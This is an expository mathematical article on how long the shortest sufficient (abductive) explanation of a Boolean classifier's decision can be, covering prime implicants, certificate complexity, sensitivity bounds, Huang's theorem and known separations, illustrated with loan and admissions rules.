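# How long the shortest sufficient explanation of a classifier's decision can be

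## What an abductive explanation is and how its size is measured

A classifier is a function that takes a description of a case and returns a decision, such as whether a bank should grant a loan. An abductive explanation is a set of facts about the case that guarantee the decision, no matter what else about the case changes. Such an explanation is much stronger than a list of "important" inputs. For some classifiers and some cases, every abductive explanation is long. How long the shortest one can be is a question about Boolean functions. Complexity theorists were studying this question under another name decades before machine learning researchers were.

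### The definitions, on a small loan rule

Most of the theory concerns Boolean classifiers, whose inputs and decision each take one of two values. Such a classifier is a function f from {0,1}ⁿ to {0,1}. Each of its n input variables is a feature, and an instance x assigns a value to every feature.

Suppose a lender runs five checks on each applicant: whether the applicant has a job, has spent two years with their current employer, has a clean credit record, has little debt, and can put down a deposit. Each check is a feature, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the lender approves applicants who pass at least three. Of the 32 possible instances, 16 lead to approval.

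A set S of features is sufficient for the decision on x if f(y) = f(x) for every instance y that agrees with x on all the features in S. Suppose an applicant passes all five checks, and we fix three of the passes, say the job, the credit record and the deposit. The two remaining checks have four possible settings, which bring the total number of passes to 3, 4, 4 or 5. The lender approves in all four cases, so the three checks form a sufficient set, and the same is true of any other three. If we fix only two passes, the other three checks have eight possible settings. The lender refuses in only one of them, where all three checks fail, but a sufficient set must give the same decision in all eight, so no two checks are sufficient.

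An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. A shortest explanation is an abductive explanation with the fewest features possible for that instance. The applicant with five passes has 16 sufficient sets: ten with three checks, five with four, and the full set. Only the ten sets of three are abductive explanations, since the larger sets remain sufficient when a check is removed. All ten are also shortest explanations, so no single one of them is "the" reason for the approval.

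An applicant who passes exactly three checks has only one explanation, the three passes together, because failing any one of them would lead to a refusal. Refusals are explained by failures in the same way. If an applicant fails every check, any three of the failures are a sufficient explanation, because passing the other two checks would not be enough for approval.

A sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, therefore notes that to check that no smaller subset of a sufficient set is also sufficient, one only has to try removing each feature on its own. It also follows that every decision has at least one abductive explanation. One can be found by starting with all n features, which are sufficient because they leave nothing to vary, and dropping features until no more can be removed without losing sufficiency.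 For a classifier that always gives the same answer, this procedure ends with the empty set.

All of this also applies to features with more than two values. One of Marques-Silva's examples is a short list of rules for deciding whether an animal is a dolphin, where body length takes three values. For an animal with no gills, few teeth, a beak and a length of 5, the only abductive explanation of the "yes" is that it has no gills and its length is 5.

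The guarantee covers every setting of the other features, including impossible ones. In the loan rule, an applicant without a job cannot have spent two years with the present employer, but the definition still counts that combination when testing whether a set of features guarantees the decision. Marques-Silva acknowledges that "not all inputs may be possible" for a real model, and restricting the guarantee to possible inputs may shorten explanations.

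A counterfactual set is a set of features that can be changed together to alter the decision, where no smaller set within it would be enough. For the applicant with five passes, any three checks form a counterfactual set, because changing all three from pass to fail alters the decision. Marques-Silva calls such a set a contrastive explanation, and complexity theorists call it a minimal sensitive block. Every sufficient set shares at least one feature with every counterfactual set.

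### Abductive explanations as prime implicants

An abductive explanation is nearly the same as a prime implicant, an older concept from logic. A term is a list of conditions joined by "and", such as "job = pass and credit record = pass and deposit = pass". It is an implicant of f if f equals 1 on every instance that meets the conditions, and a prime implicant if removing any condition would stop it from being an implicant.

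Let x be an instance with f(x) = 1, and let S be a set of features. Let t be the term that requires each feature in S to have its value in x. S is sufficient exactly when f equals 1 wherever t holds, that is, when t is an implicant of f. Removing a feature from S removes its condition from t, so a sufficient S is minimal exactly when t is prime. The same argument applies to the negation of f when f(x) = 0. The abductive explanations of a decision are therefore the prime implicants of f, or of its negation, that the instance satisfies.

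The last condition can rule out some of a classifier's prime implicants as explanations. The loan rule has ten prime implicants for approval, one for each choice of three passes. All ten fit an applicant with five passes, four fit an applicant with four, and one fits an applicant with three. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, make the same point with a college that admits anyone who passed the entrance exam and has at least one of a good grade average, work experience or a previous application. The admission rule has three prime implicants, each pairing the exam with one of the other conditions. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has worked, but has poor grades, so he satisfies two of the three, and those two are the explanations of his admission.

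### One idea, several names

Machine-learning work on the subject began with two teams working independently. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, converted probabilistic classifiers into decision diagrams that always give the same answers as the classifiers, then computed prime implicants from the diagrams. They called the result a PI-explanation and the number of features in it the length. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, started from abduction, which looks for hypotheses from which an observation would follow. They treated the prediction as the observation, the feature values of the instance as the candidate hypotheses, and a logical encoding of the model as the background theory. This is the origin of the term "abductive explanation", which later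 papers shorten to AXp. Darwiche and Hirth then renamed the PI-explanation a "sufficient reason", partly to make room for further notions such as the complete reason, which joins all the sufficient reasons for a decision with "or".

The meaning of "sufficient reason" has since changed. Darwiche and Hirth require a sufficient reason to contain nothing superfluous. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) and *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) use the term for any sufficient set, so the whole instance counts as a sufficient reason for its own classification. *EXPLAINER* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) notes both usages and avoids the ambiguity by using the terms weak abductive explanation, abductive explanation and minimum abductive explanation. A theorem about "sufficient reasons" can therefore mean quite different things depending on which definition the paper uses.

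Complexity theorists came to the idea from query complexity, the study of how many input bits an algorithm must read to be sure of the output. A certificate is an assignment of values to some of the variables that forces the value of the function. *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity* (Buhrman and de Wolf, 2000) surveys the resulting measure, certificate complexity. *Variations on the Sensitivity Conjecture* (Hatami, Kulkarni and Pankratov, 2010) gives its other name, non-deterministic decision tree complexity, which refers to the number of bits one would have to read if a lucky guess showed where to look. A certificate at x is a sufficient set together with its values, so results about certificates also apply to explanations. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) makes this link explicit and adds that small certificates are desirable because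 they cover more inputs. In the lender example, a set of three checks covers four of the 32 instances, and a set of four covers two.

Shih and colleagues also define a "minimum-cardinality explanation", which, despite its name, is not in general a shortest explanation. For a positive decision, it keeps all the features with value 0 fixed and uses as few of the 1s as are needed to preserve the decision. They computed both kinds of explanation for a classifier that predicts the party of a member of Congress from 16 votes. For one Republican, the minimum-cardinality explanations contained three yes-votes each, while the two shortest of the 30 PI-explanations contained nine votes. The PI-explanations are longer because their votes must guarantee the decision whatever the other votes are, while the three yes-votes guarantee it only if the no-votes stay the same.

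### Three meanings of "size"

The size of a shortest explanation at one instance is the certificate complexity of f at x:

C(f,x) = the smallest |S| among the sets S that are sufficient for f at x.

The certificate complexity of the classifier is the largest of these values:

C(f) = the maximum of C(f,x) over all instances x.

The worst case here is C(f), the size of the shortest explanation for the instance that needs the most features. A lender can promise every applicant an explanation with at most k features exactly when C(f) ≤ k.

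C(f) can differ from the length of the longest abductive explanation, that is, the longest set from which nothing can be dropped. The two are easy to confuse because "minimal" can mean either "with nothing superfluous" or "as small as possible". Shih and colleagues introduce PI-explanations as the "smallest subset of features" with the required property, although their formal definition requires only that nothing can be dropped. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) reserves "minimum-size abductive explanation" for one that has the shortest possible length.

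Two examples pull the quantities apart. In an admissions classifier from Shih and colleagues, the features are work experience, first-time application, entrance exam and grade average. A student who is positive on all four has three explanations:

- work experience and grades;
- work experience, first application and exam;
- first application, exam and grades.

The shortest explanation has two features, so C(f,x) = 2 for this student. Another student has everything except the grades, which leaves only the explanation with work experience, first application and exam. It has three features, and no decision of this classifier needs more, so C(f) = 3.

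Separating C(f) from the longest abductive explanation requires a different kind of rule, such as the address function described by Buhrman and de Wolf. Its first k features give a position in binary, and its output is the value stored at that position among 2ᵏ further features. With k = 2 there are two address features and four data features. The two address features and the data feature they point to always suffice, so C(f) is at most 3. If all four data features of an instance are 1, those four also suffice, because the output is 1 wherever the address points. None of them can be dropped, because the address could then point to the missing one, which could be 0. The four therefore form an abductive explanation. No two features suffice for this instance, because whichever two are fixed, the address can still point to a data feature that is free to be 0. So C(f) is exactly 3, one less than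 the length of the four-feature explanation.

| Classifier and instance | C(f,x) | C(f) | Longest abductive explanation, over all instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan rule, all five checks passed | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Admissions rule, positive on all four features | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Address function with k = 2, all data features 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The last two columns agree for the loan and admissions rules because both rules are monotone, so turning a feature from 0 to 1 never turns a yes into a no. In a monotone rule, every feature in an abductive explanation of a yes has value 1, since a feature with value 0 could be dropped without loss. If we keep those features at 1 and set all others to 0, the decision is still yes. But if we remove any one feature from the explanation, some instance that matches the remaining features gets a no. The instance in which the removed feature and all the outside features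 are 0 is at least as unfavourable, so it gets a no too. Each feature of the explanation is therefore indispensable at the new instance, and the shortest explanation there is as long as the one we started with. The same argument covers decisions of no if we swap 0 with 1 and yes with no. It does not apply to the address function, which is not monotone because changing an address feature from 0 to 1 can move the pointer from a 1 to a 0.

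Two other quantities have similar names. *Decision Tree Complexity versus Block Sensitivity and Degree* (2022) lists a "minimum certificate complexity", the size of the smallest certificate across all instances, which describes the easiest instance instead of the hardest. According to *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, some authors measure explanations against a "certificate complexity" that averages C(f,x) over all instances. These quantities can differ greatly from C(f). Suppose a fraud screen raises an alarm when at least one of ten warning signs is present. Any sign that is present explains the alarm, so the minimum is 1. When there is no alarm, the explanation must include the absence of all ten signs, so C(f) = 10. Only one of the 1,024 instances produces no alarm, so the average is 1,033/1,024, or about 1.01.

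The average of 1.01 accurately describes a randomly drawn instance, but in practice the instance with no warning signs may well be the most common. The maximum does not depend on how often each instance occurs. For a family of classifiers, such as all decision trees of a given depth, the worst case is the largest C(f) of any member, and with n features it is at most n.

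## Bounds from the changes that would alter the decision

To check that a set of features is sufficient, it is enough to look at the counterfactual sets of x, which are the minimal changes that alter the decision. This avoids having to consider every instance that agrees with x on those features, of which there may be very many. Finding C(f,x) then becomes a covering problem, and the main general bounds on the size of explanations come from studying it.

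### Explanations as hitting sets

A set S of features is sufficient for the decision on x exactly when S contains at least one feature from every counterfactual set of x.

If S shares no feature with some counterfactual set, then changing that set alters the decision while leaving S fixed, so S is not sufficient. Conversely, suppose that S is not sufficient. Then some instance y agrees with x on S but gets the other decision. Let D be the set of features on which x and y differ. Changing D alters the decision, and D shares no feature with S. If we drop features from D for as long as changing the remaining ones still alters the decision, we are left with a counterfactual set that shares no feature with S.

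A set that meets every member of a family is called a hitting set for that family, so C(f,x) is the size of the smallest hitting set for the counterfactual sets of x. Li and Zhang (2026) give essentially this proof in *Block Sensitivity and Certificate Complexity of Rotation Symmetric Boolean Functions* and describe the identity as standard.

The loan rule requires three passes out of five. Suppose an applicant passes everything except the deposit. The lender would still approve if one of the four passes became a failure, but not if two did. The counterfactual sets are therefore the six pairs of passed checks. The deposit is in none of them, because passing it could only help. Two passed checks are not a hitting set, since they miss the pair formed by the other two. Any three passed checks leave out only one, so they include at least one check from every pair, and C(f,x) = 3.

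### A chain of measures at one instance

Three easier quantities bound C(f,x) from below. The sensitivity s(f,x) is the number of single features whose change alters the decision. The block sensitivity bs(f,x) is the largest number of counterfactual sets that share no feature with one another. For the third, give each feature a weight of zero or more so that the weights in every counterfactual set add up to at least 1. The smallest possible total weight is the size of a fractional hitting set, written fbs(f,x). At every instance,

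s(f,x) ≤ bs(f,x) ≤ fbs(f,x) ≤ C(f,x).

Each feature that alters the decision on its own forms a one-member counterfactual set, and these sets do not overlap, which gives the first inequality. For the second, suppose no two of k counterfactual sets share a feature. Each set has weight at least 1 and no feature counts twice, so the total weight is at least k. For the third, we assign weight 1 to the members of a smallest hitting set and 0 to all other features. Every counterfactual set then has weight at least 1, and the total weight is C(f,x).

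For the applicant with four passes, s(f,x) = 0. The four passed checks split into two disjoint pairs, so bs(f,x) = 2. If each passed check has weight one half, every pair has weight 1 and the total weight is 2. The chain rules out a smaller total, so fbs(f,x) = 2 as well, although the shortest explanation needs three features.

| Checks passed | Counterfactual sets | s(f,x) | bs(f,x) | fbs(f,x) | C(f,x) |
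|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | the ten triples of checks | 0 | 1 | 5/3 | 3 |
| 4 | the six pairs of passed checks | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | the three passed checks, one at a time | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The abbreviation fbs stands for fractional block sensitivity, a name that comes from a second description of the same number. This description puts weights on the counterfactual sets instead of the features, and makes the total weight as large as possible while the sets containing any one feature weigh at most 1 together. Ben-David, Hatami and Tal (2016) note in *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* that the two problems are dual linear programs, so their best values are equal. The second description confirms the 5/3 in the table. Each check belongs to six of the ten triples, so every triple can have a weight of 1/6, and the total is 10/6.

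Kayal, Laplante and colleagues (2026), in *Certification complexity of Boolean functions*, interpret these measures as the number of features a checker must read. The checker is given an instance z and its decision, then receives an instance x that it can read one feature at a time. It must accept if x = z and reject if x gets the other decision; otherwise either answer will do. A checker that follows a fixed procedure can read the features of a shortest explanation of z and accept if they all match. It cannot read fewer, because the features it reads before accepting z must form a sufficient set. In the worst case over z, the number it must read is therefore exactly C(f). Kayal and colleagues prove that this number is the same for a randomised checker that never errs but may give up half the time.

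If the checker may err a third of the time, the number of readings it needs falls to fbs(f), up to a constant factor. To see why this many are enough, let W be the total weight of a best fractional hitting set at z, and let the checker draw features at random in proportion to their weights. If x gets the other decision, the features on which x and z differ have total weight at least 1. Each draw therefore finds a difference with probability at least 1/W, and after about 1.1 × W draws the chance that every draw has missed is below one third.

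A few random checks can often distinguish applicants with different decisions, even when the shortest sufficient explanation is long. Suppose a lender runs 100 checks and approves applicants who pass at least 51, and let z be an applicant who fails them all. The counterfactual sets are all the groups of 51 checks, about 10²⁹ of them. No two are disjoint, so bs(f,z) = 1. A weight of 1/51 on each check gives fbs(f,z) = 100/51, just under 2, while the shortest explanation needs 50 failures to guarantee rejection. An approved applicant x fails at most 49 checks, so two checks drawn at random are both failures with a probability of at most 0.49², or about 24 percent. Otherwise, at least one is a pass, which distinguishes x from z.

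Chakraborty and Gal (2026), in *Nearly Tight Bounds on the Block Number of Boolean Functions*, bound the number of counterfactual sets an instance can have in terms of the function's sensitivity and the size of the sets. An instance with many such sets can still have a short explanation, since one feature may belong to many of them.

### Two upper bounds

Suppose that the nearest instance with the other decision is r changes away from x. Then

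C(f,x) ≤ n − r + 1.

Every counterfactual set has at least r features. Any n − r + 1 features leave out r − 1, too few to contain a counterfactual set, so they form a hitting set. The shortest sufficient explanation therefore has at most n − r + 1 features, and this bound falls by only one for each extra change needed to overturn the decision. The applicant who fails all 100 checks is 51 changes from approval, and the shortest explanation has exactly 100 − 51 + 1 = 50 features.

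The bound is looser when some features belong to no counterfactual set. For the loan applicant with four passes, r = 2 and the bound is 4, although three features are enough. Counting only the m features that appear in at least one counterfactual set improves the bound to m − r + 1, by the same argument. This applicant has m = 4, which gives the correct value of 3. When r = 1, the original bound is n, and an instance needs all n features if flipping any one of them changes the decision.

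A bound for the whole function starts from its sensitivity s(f), the largest value of s(f,x) over all instances. Nalli, Polisetty and Sarma (2026) note in *On Condensation of Block Sensitivity* that s(f) equals C(f) for monotone functions, such as the loan rule. This follows from the argument that compared the shortest and longest explanations of a monotone rule, because changing any one feature of the explanation alters the decision at the instance constructed there.

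Without monotonicity, s(f) and C(f) can differ. Li and Zhang study a function of six features, numbered around a ring, whose value is 1 when the number of neighbouring pairs that are both 1 is odd. Changing one feature alters the value only if its two neighbours differ. These two neighbours are two steps apart on the ring, and joining all features that are two steps apart gives two triangles. At most two of the three pairs in each triangle can differ, so s(f) is at most 4. The input where features 4 and 5 are 1 and the rest are 0 reaches this bound, because changing any one of features 3 to 6 alters the value, so s(f) = 4. Changing feature 1 or feature 2 alone does not alter the value, but changing both does. An explanation for this input must therefore include features 3 to 6 and one of features 1 and 2, so C(f) = 5.

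The gap between sensitivity and explanation size has a limit, which *Quantum Implications of Huang's Sensitivity Theorem* (2020) attributes to the complexity theorist Noam Nisan:

C(f) ≤ s(f) · bs(f).

To prove it, we take any instance x and collect disjoint counterfactual sets until no more can be added. The collection has at most bs(f) sets. Every counterfactual set of x shares a feature with their union, because otherwise it could have been added. The union is therefore sufficient, and it remains to bound the size of each set B in the collection. Changing all the features in B gives an instance y with the other decision. Changing any one of them back restores the original decision, since no smaller part of B is enough to alter it. Each feature in B can therefore change the decision at y on its own, so B has at most s(f) features.

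Nalli and colleagues analyse a function whose explanations are much longer than its sensitivity. In a small version, a plant has nine machines, each with three groups of three sensors, giving 81 features. An alarm sounds if, on at least one machine, one group is entirely on and the machine's other six sensors are off. When all the sensors are off, the alarm is silent, and turning on one or two sensors leaves it silent. But to guarantee the silence, an explanation must include an "off" reading from each of the 27 groups, since any group left out could be entirely on. Yet for any set of readings, at most nine sensors could each change the decision alone. If the alarm is sounding because of one machine, only that machine's nine sensors can stop it. If the alarm is silent, each machine has at most one sensor that could set it off alone. In general, the function has k⁴ features, a sensitivity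 of k² and explanations of size k³.

### Huang's theorem

Nisan's bound involves block sensitivity as well as sensitivity, and for decades nobody knew whether a function with small sensitivity must also have small block sensitivity. Nisan and Mario Szegedy conjectured that a fixed power of s(f) always bounds bs(f). The largest gaps anyone found were quadratic. According to *New separation between s(f) and bs(f)* (2011), Rubinstein built a function with bs(f) = ½s(f)², and Virza improved this to ½s(f)² + ½s(f). The best upper bound on block sensitivity was still exponential in sensitivity when Huang (2019) proved the conjecture in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture*.

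Huang's proof concerns the n-dimensional cube, whose 2ⁿ corners are the instances and whose neighbouring corners differ in one feature. Half the corners have an even number of 1s, and no two of these are neighbours. Huang showed that in any set of more than half the corners, some corner has at least √n neighbours in the set.

Huang's proof uses a matrix A with a row and a column for each corner. Its entries are +1 or −1 for neighbouring corners and 0 elsewhere, with the signs chosen so that A² is n times the identity matrix. The eigenvalues of A are then √n and −√n, and because the diagonal of A is zero, each occurs 2ⁿ⁻¹ times. So the vectors v with Av = √n·v form a space of dimension 2ⁿ⁻¹. The vectors that are zero outside the chosen corners form a space of dimension 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1. These dimensions add up to more than 2ⁿ, so some nonzero v lies in both spaces. Let u be the corner where v has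 its largest absolute value. At u, the equation Av = √n·v expresses √n·v(u) as a sum of the values of v at the chosen neighbours of u, with some signs reversed. None of these values is larger in absolute value than v(u), so u has at least √n chosen neighbours.

Every Boolean function f equals exactly one polynomial in which no feature is multiplied by itself. The degree of f, written deg(f), is the largest number of features multiplied together in any one term of that polynomial. The loan rule is the sum of the ten products of three checks, minus three times the sum of the five products of four, plus six times the product of all five, so its degree is 5.

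Huang's theorem implies that s(f) ≥ √deg(f). Take a longest product in the polynomial, with d = deg(f) features, and set all other features to 0. This leaves a function g on d features whose polynomial still contains the full product. Fixing features cannot increase sensitivity, so it is enough to show that s(g) ≥ √d. Let h be the function that agrees with g on instances with an even number of 1s and has the opposite value on the others. Up to sign, the coefficient of the full product is the number of even instances with g = 1 minus the number of odd instances with g = 1. This coefficient would be zero if h equalled 1 on exactly half the instances. It is not zero, so h takes one of its values on more than half of them. By the theorem, one of these instances has at least √d neighbours with the same value of h. Neighbours differ in parity, so g has a different value on each of these neighbours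 than on the instance itself, and s(g) ≥ √d.

Explanation size now has a bound in terms of sensitivity alone. *Separating QMA from the QCMA Hierarchy via a Switching Lemma for Polynomials* (2026) cites the inequality fbs(f) ≤ (π²/4)·deg(f)². Putting it together with the chain, Nisan's bound and Huang's theorem,

C(f) ≤ s(f)·bs(f) ≤ (π²/4)·s(f)·deg(f)² ≤ (π²/4)·s(f)⁵.

The bound does not depend on the number of features. If no instance has more than ten single changes that would alter its decision, every decision has an explanation with fewer than 250,000 features, even if the classifier has billions. The guarantee is weak in the other direction. If some decision needs 1,000 features to explain, it follows only that some instance has at least four single changes that would alter its decision.

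A function of high degree can still have short explanations. The Tribes function, which Kayal and colleagues use as an example, divides the features into groups and outputs yes if every group contains a 1. With ten groups of ten features, its degree is 100. Explaining a yes takes one 1 from each group, and explaining a no takes all ten zeros from one group, so C(f) = 10. The sensitivity is also 10, so Huang's inequality holds with equality.

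### Long explanations where few single changes matter

The upper bounds do not settle how long explanations can become. *Optimal Unambiguous DNFs and Alon-Saks-Seymour* (Pabbaraju, 2026) gives the strongest examples to date for sensitivity and degree. The table below compares explanation sizes with the proven limits, ignoring constant factors. It also includes approximate degree, the lowest degree of a polynomial that stays within 1/3 of f on every instance.

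| Measure of the function | Largest known C(f) | Proven upper limit on C(f) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, s | s³ | s⁵ |
| Degree, d | d² | d³ |
| Approximate degree, a | a⁴, up to logarithmic factors | a⁴ |

Only the last row is settled. Its upper bound follows from Nisan's bound and an inequality by Nisan and Szegedy, bs(f) ≤ 6a². Pabbaraju's example and an independent one in Balodis's *An Optimal Separation Between Certificate Complexity and Approximate Degree* (2026) raised the lower bound to match. The best earlier lower bound was a³, from a function inspired by the board game Hex. For sensitivity, Ben-David and colleagues raised the lower bound to s to the power 2.22 in 2016. Later work came within logarithmic factors of s³, and Pabbaraju then removed those factors.

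Pabbaraju's examples start from a function that has a short explanation for every yes but needs a very long one for some no. A DNF is a list of terms joined by "or", and it is unambiguous if no instance satisfies two of its terms. The rule "has a job, or has a deposit" is ambiguous because some applicants have both, but "has a job, or has no job and has a deposit" is equivalent and unambiguous. Each term of an unambiguous DNF can be written as a product of factors xᵢ and 1 − xᵢ. At most one term holds at a time, so adding the products gives the function's polynomial. Its degree is therefore at most the DNF's width, which is the number of conditions in the longest term.

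The construction uses n² features, in n groups of n. There is one term for each choice of a group and half its features, and it requires the chosen half to be 1 and the rest of the group to be 0. To stop terms from different groups from holding together, Pabbaraju adds conditions to each term. For every pair of groups, he ranks each group's features at random. A term from one group then also requires the top k features of the other to be 0, where k is the best rank in the term's chosen half. When two terms come from different groups, the one with the larger k requires the other's best-ranked chosen feature to be 0, while the other requires it to be 1, so they cannot both hold. Half of a group nearly always includes a feature ranked close to the top, so these extra conditions are few. *Near-Optimal Separations of Certificate Complexity from Randomized and Quantum Query Complexity* (Ambainis,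 Iraids and Kokainis, 2026) gives a slightly simpler version in which no term has more than 9n conditions.

The instance where every feature is 0 gets a no, and its counterfactual sets are exactly the half-groups that the terms require to be 1. With n = 100, hitting every set of 50 features in a group of 100 takes 51 features, so the explanation needs 51 from each group, or 5,100 in total. Every yes has an explanation with at most 900 features. As n grows, the length for this no grows like n² and the bound for a yes grows like n, which gives the quadratic gap for degree. The explanation is long for the same reason as in the loan example. At most two half-groups in a group can be disjoint, just as at most two pairs among four passed checks can be, but hitting every half-group in the group takes 51 features.

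Pabbaraju uses a transformation from Ben-David and colleagues to turn a quadratic gap into a cubic gap for sensitivity. Let w be the width of the DNF. The new function takes three inputs to the DNF and outputs yes only if all three satisfy the same term. A single change can turn a no into a yes only if two of the inputs already satisfy a common term and the third fails it in one place, so at most one such change exists. The final function joins 3w copies of this one with "or". When it outputs no, at most one change matters in each copy, so at most 3w matter in total. If exactly one copy outputs yes, only the features in its three satisfied terms matter, which is again at most 3w. If several copies output yes, no single change matters. But explaining a no requires explaining why every copy outputs no. When all features are 0, each copy needs at least as many features as the DNF did, because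 a term that fits all the revealed features could hold in all three inputs. The explanation therefore has length proportional to w³.

With n = 100 and w = 900, the final function has 81 million features. At any instance, at most 2,700 of them alter the decision when changed alone. When every feature is 0, no change to fewer than 150 features alters the decision, yet the shortest sufficient explanation has at least 13,770,000 features. Testing this classifier by changing one feature at a time would show that single changes rarely alter the decision, but not that a few features are enough to explain it. A sufficient explanation must fix enough features to block every combination of changes that would alter the decision, and here there are far too many combinations for a short list of features to block.

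The true limit, which could be anywhere from s³ to s⁵, depends on how large block sensitivity can be relative to sensitivity. If bs(f) never exceeded a constant times s(f)², Nisan's bound would limit C(f) to the order of s(f)³, and Pabbaraju's example would be the best possible. No known function rules this out. Unambiguous DNFs alone are unlikely to yield one that does, because Ben-David and colleagues proved that fbs(f) is always less than twice the width of such a DNF, which limits this method to at most a quadratic gap between block sensitivity and sensitivity.

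Explanations can also need many more features than a procedure has to read to make the decision. This cannot happen with a deterministic procedure that is always right, because the features it reads are a sufficient set. Ben-David and Kothari (2026), in *Randomized query complexity can beat certificate complexity*, show that it can happen with a randomised procedure that is right at least two thirds of the time on every instance. Their function decides whether a tournament has a champion. The tournament has 2n countries with n athletes each, and every two countries meet in a race. A champion is an athlete who beats every other athlete in all of their races, has fewer than n non-athletes finish ahead of them in total, and has filed a form that correctly lists their finishing positions.

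A champion must come first in at least half of their races, so a few randomly chosen races per country will very probably reveal the champion's name. The procedure then compares the candidates two at a time, discards one each time, and checks the form of the last one left. It reads on the order of n log n bits. Explaining why there is no champion may require ruling out each of the 2n² athletes. Suppose the results list only non-athletes and every form contains only zeros. Whichever n²/2 bits are read, there is still some athlete whose form is unread and whose races have room for them near the front. Ambainis and colleagues independently found a function whose gap is quadratic without the logarithmic factor, and a general theorem rules out a larger gap.

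## Functions whose explanations must mention every feature

An instance needs all n features in its explanation if flipping each feature alone changes the decision, since each feature is then a counterfactual set on its own. No other instance needs all n, so the instances that require the longest possible explanations are easy to recognise even when C(f,x) is hard to compute.

### The exact test

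An instance is fully sensitive if its decision changes whichever single feature we flip. The test is:

C(f,x) = n exactly when x is fully sensitive.

As just shown, a fully sensitive instance needs all n features. Conversely, an instance x that needs all n features is fully sensitive. If flipping some feature i left the decision unchanged, the other n − 1 features would be sufficient, because the only instances that agree with x on them are x itself and x with feature i flipped, and both would get the same decision. Li and Zhang use the converse in the form "C(f) = n implies s(f) = n".

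For a classifier with n features, the test takes n + 1 evaluations, one for x and one for each flip.

Parity outputs 1 when an odd number of features are 1. Flipping any feature changes the output, so all 2ⁿ instances are fully sensitive and the explanation of every decision must include all n features. Allowing a small chance of error does not shorten the explanation either, because knowing 99 of 100 features gives no information about the output if the last one is a fair coin toss.

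Parity and its negation are the only functions for which every instance needs all n features. Suppose f has this property. We can reach any instance from the all-zeros instance by turning on its 1s one at a time, and each step reverses the decision. So f has the same value as at all zeros on every instance with an even number of 1s, and the opposite value on the rest. If the value at all zeros is 0, f is parity, and if it is 1, f is the negation of parity.

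A small change to parity shows that the test works only for length n. Take parity on 100 features and reverse its output at a single instance z. Flipping one feature of z no longer changes the decision, but flipping any two does. The counterfactual sets of z are therefore all the pairs of features. A sufficient explanation must include at least one feature from every pair, so it can omit only one feature. Thus s(f,z) = 0 while C(f,z) = 99. The 100 neighbours of z also need 99 features each, and every other instance still needs 100.

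Among monotone functions, only AND and OR on all n features have a fully sensitive instance. Suppose f is monotone and x is a fully sensitive instance with the decision yes. Turning a 0 into a 1 cannot change a yes to a no, so x contains no 0s. Turning off any one feature gives a no, and by monotonicity so does turning off more, so f is AND. If the decision at x is no, the same argument with 0 and 1 swapped shows that f is OR. The fraud screen with ten warning signs is an OR, which is why explaining the absence of an alarm took all ten features.

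### When only the number of 1s matters

A function is symmetric if its value depends only on how many features are 1. The loan rule, AND, OR, parity and majority are all symmetric. We can list such a function's values for the counts 0, 1, 2, …, n and divide the list into runs, or stretches of consecutive counts with the same value. The loan rule's values are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, which form two runs of length 3.

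Dahiya and Mahajan (2022), in *On (Simple) Decision Tree Rank*, prove that the length of the shortest run determines the worst case. If L is that length and f is not constant, then

C(f) = n − L + 1.

The proof gives the explanation size at every instance. Let x be an instance whose number of 1s lies in a run from a to b. If we fix a of its 1s and n − b of its 0s, every instance that agrees with x on them has between a and b features equal to 1, so the decision is the same. No set with fewer than a + n − b features is sufficient, because it would include fewer than a of the 1s or fewer than n − b of the 0s. If it includes fewer than a of the 1s, we can change other 1s to 0s until exactly a − 1 remain, and the decision changes. If it includes fewer than n − b of the 0s, we can change other 0s to 1s until b + 1 features equal 1, and the decision changes again. (The first case cannot occur when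 a = 0, nor the second when b = n.) So C(f,x) = n − (b − a), which is largest on the shortest run.

| Rule on 100 features | Runs of counts | Shortest explanation on each run | C(f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | each count on its own | 100 everywhere | 100 |
| AND | 0–99, 100 | 1, 100 | 100 |
| Majority (at least 51) | 0–50, 51–100 | 50, 51 | 51 |
| Between 40 and 60 | 0–39, 40–60, 61–100 | 61, 80, 61 | 80 |

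The last rule could describe a monitor that stays silent when between 40 and 60 of its 100 sensors are on. Explaining the silence takes 40 sensors that are on, to show that the count isn't too low, and 40 that are off, to show that it isn't too high. Explanations for majority are much shorter because they only have to rule out counts on one side. If we narrow the band to exactly 50 sensors, the middle run has length 1 and explaining the silence takes all 100 readings.

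Explaining a function's output can take every feature for many instances and far fewer for the rest. One of Dahiya and Mahajan's examples outputs 1 when either majority or parity does. With five features, its values are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 as the number of features equal to 1 goes from 0 to 5. The counts 0, 1 and 2 are each a run of length 1, so 16 of the 32 instances need all five features, and the other 16 need only three.

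Most symmetric functions have a run of length 1. With ten features there are eleven possible counts, and so 2¹¹ = 2,048 symmetric functions. There are 55 ways to divide the eleven counts into runs of length 2 or more, and each gives two functions, depending on the value of the first run. So only 110 of the 2,048 functions have no fully sensitive instance. The share of such functions tends to zero as n grows.

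### Elementary symmetric functions

The elementary symmetric function of degree d counts the groups of d features that are all 1 and outputs 1 if the count is odd. If w features are 1, the count is the binomial coefficient "w choose d". Degree 1 gives parity and degree n gives AND. *Certificate Complexity of Elementary Symmetric Boolean Functions of Arbitrary Degree* (Zhang and Li, 2026) determines C(f) for every d and n. Zhang and Li's earlier work had settled the odd degrees and the powers of two but left the other even degrees open.

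The classification combines the run formula with Lucas's theorem, which implies that "w choose d" is odd exactly when every binary digit that is 1 in d is also 1 in w. Six is 110 in binary, so "w choose 6" is odd for w = 6 (110) and w = 7 (111), even for w from 8 to 13, and odd again for w = 14 (1110) and w = 15 (1111).

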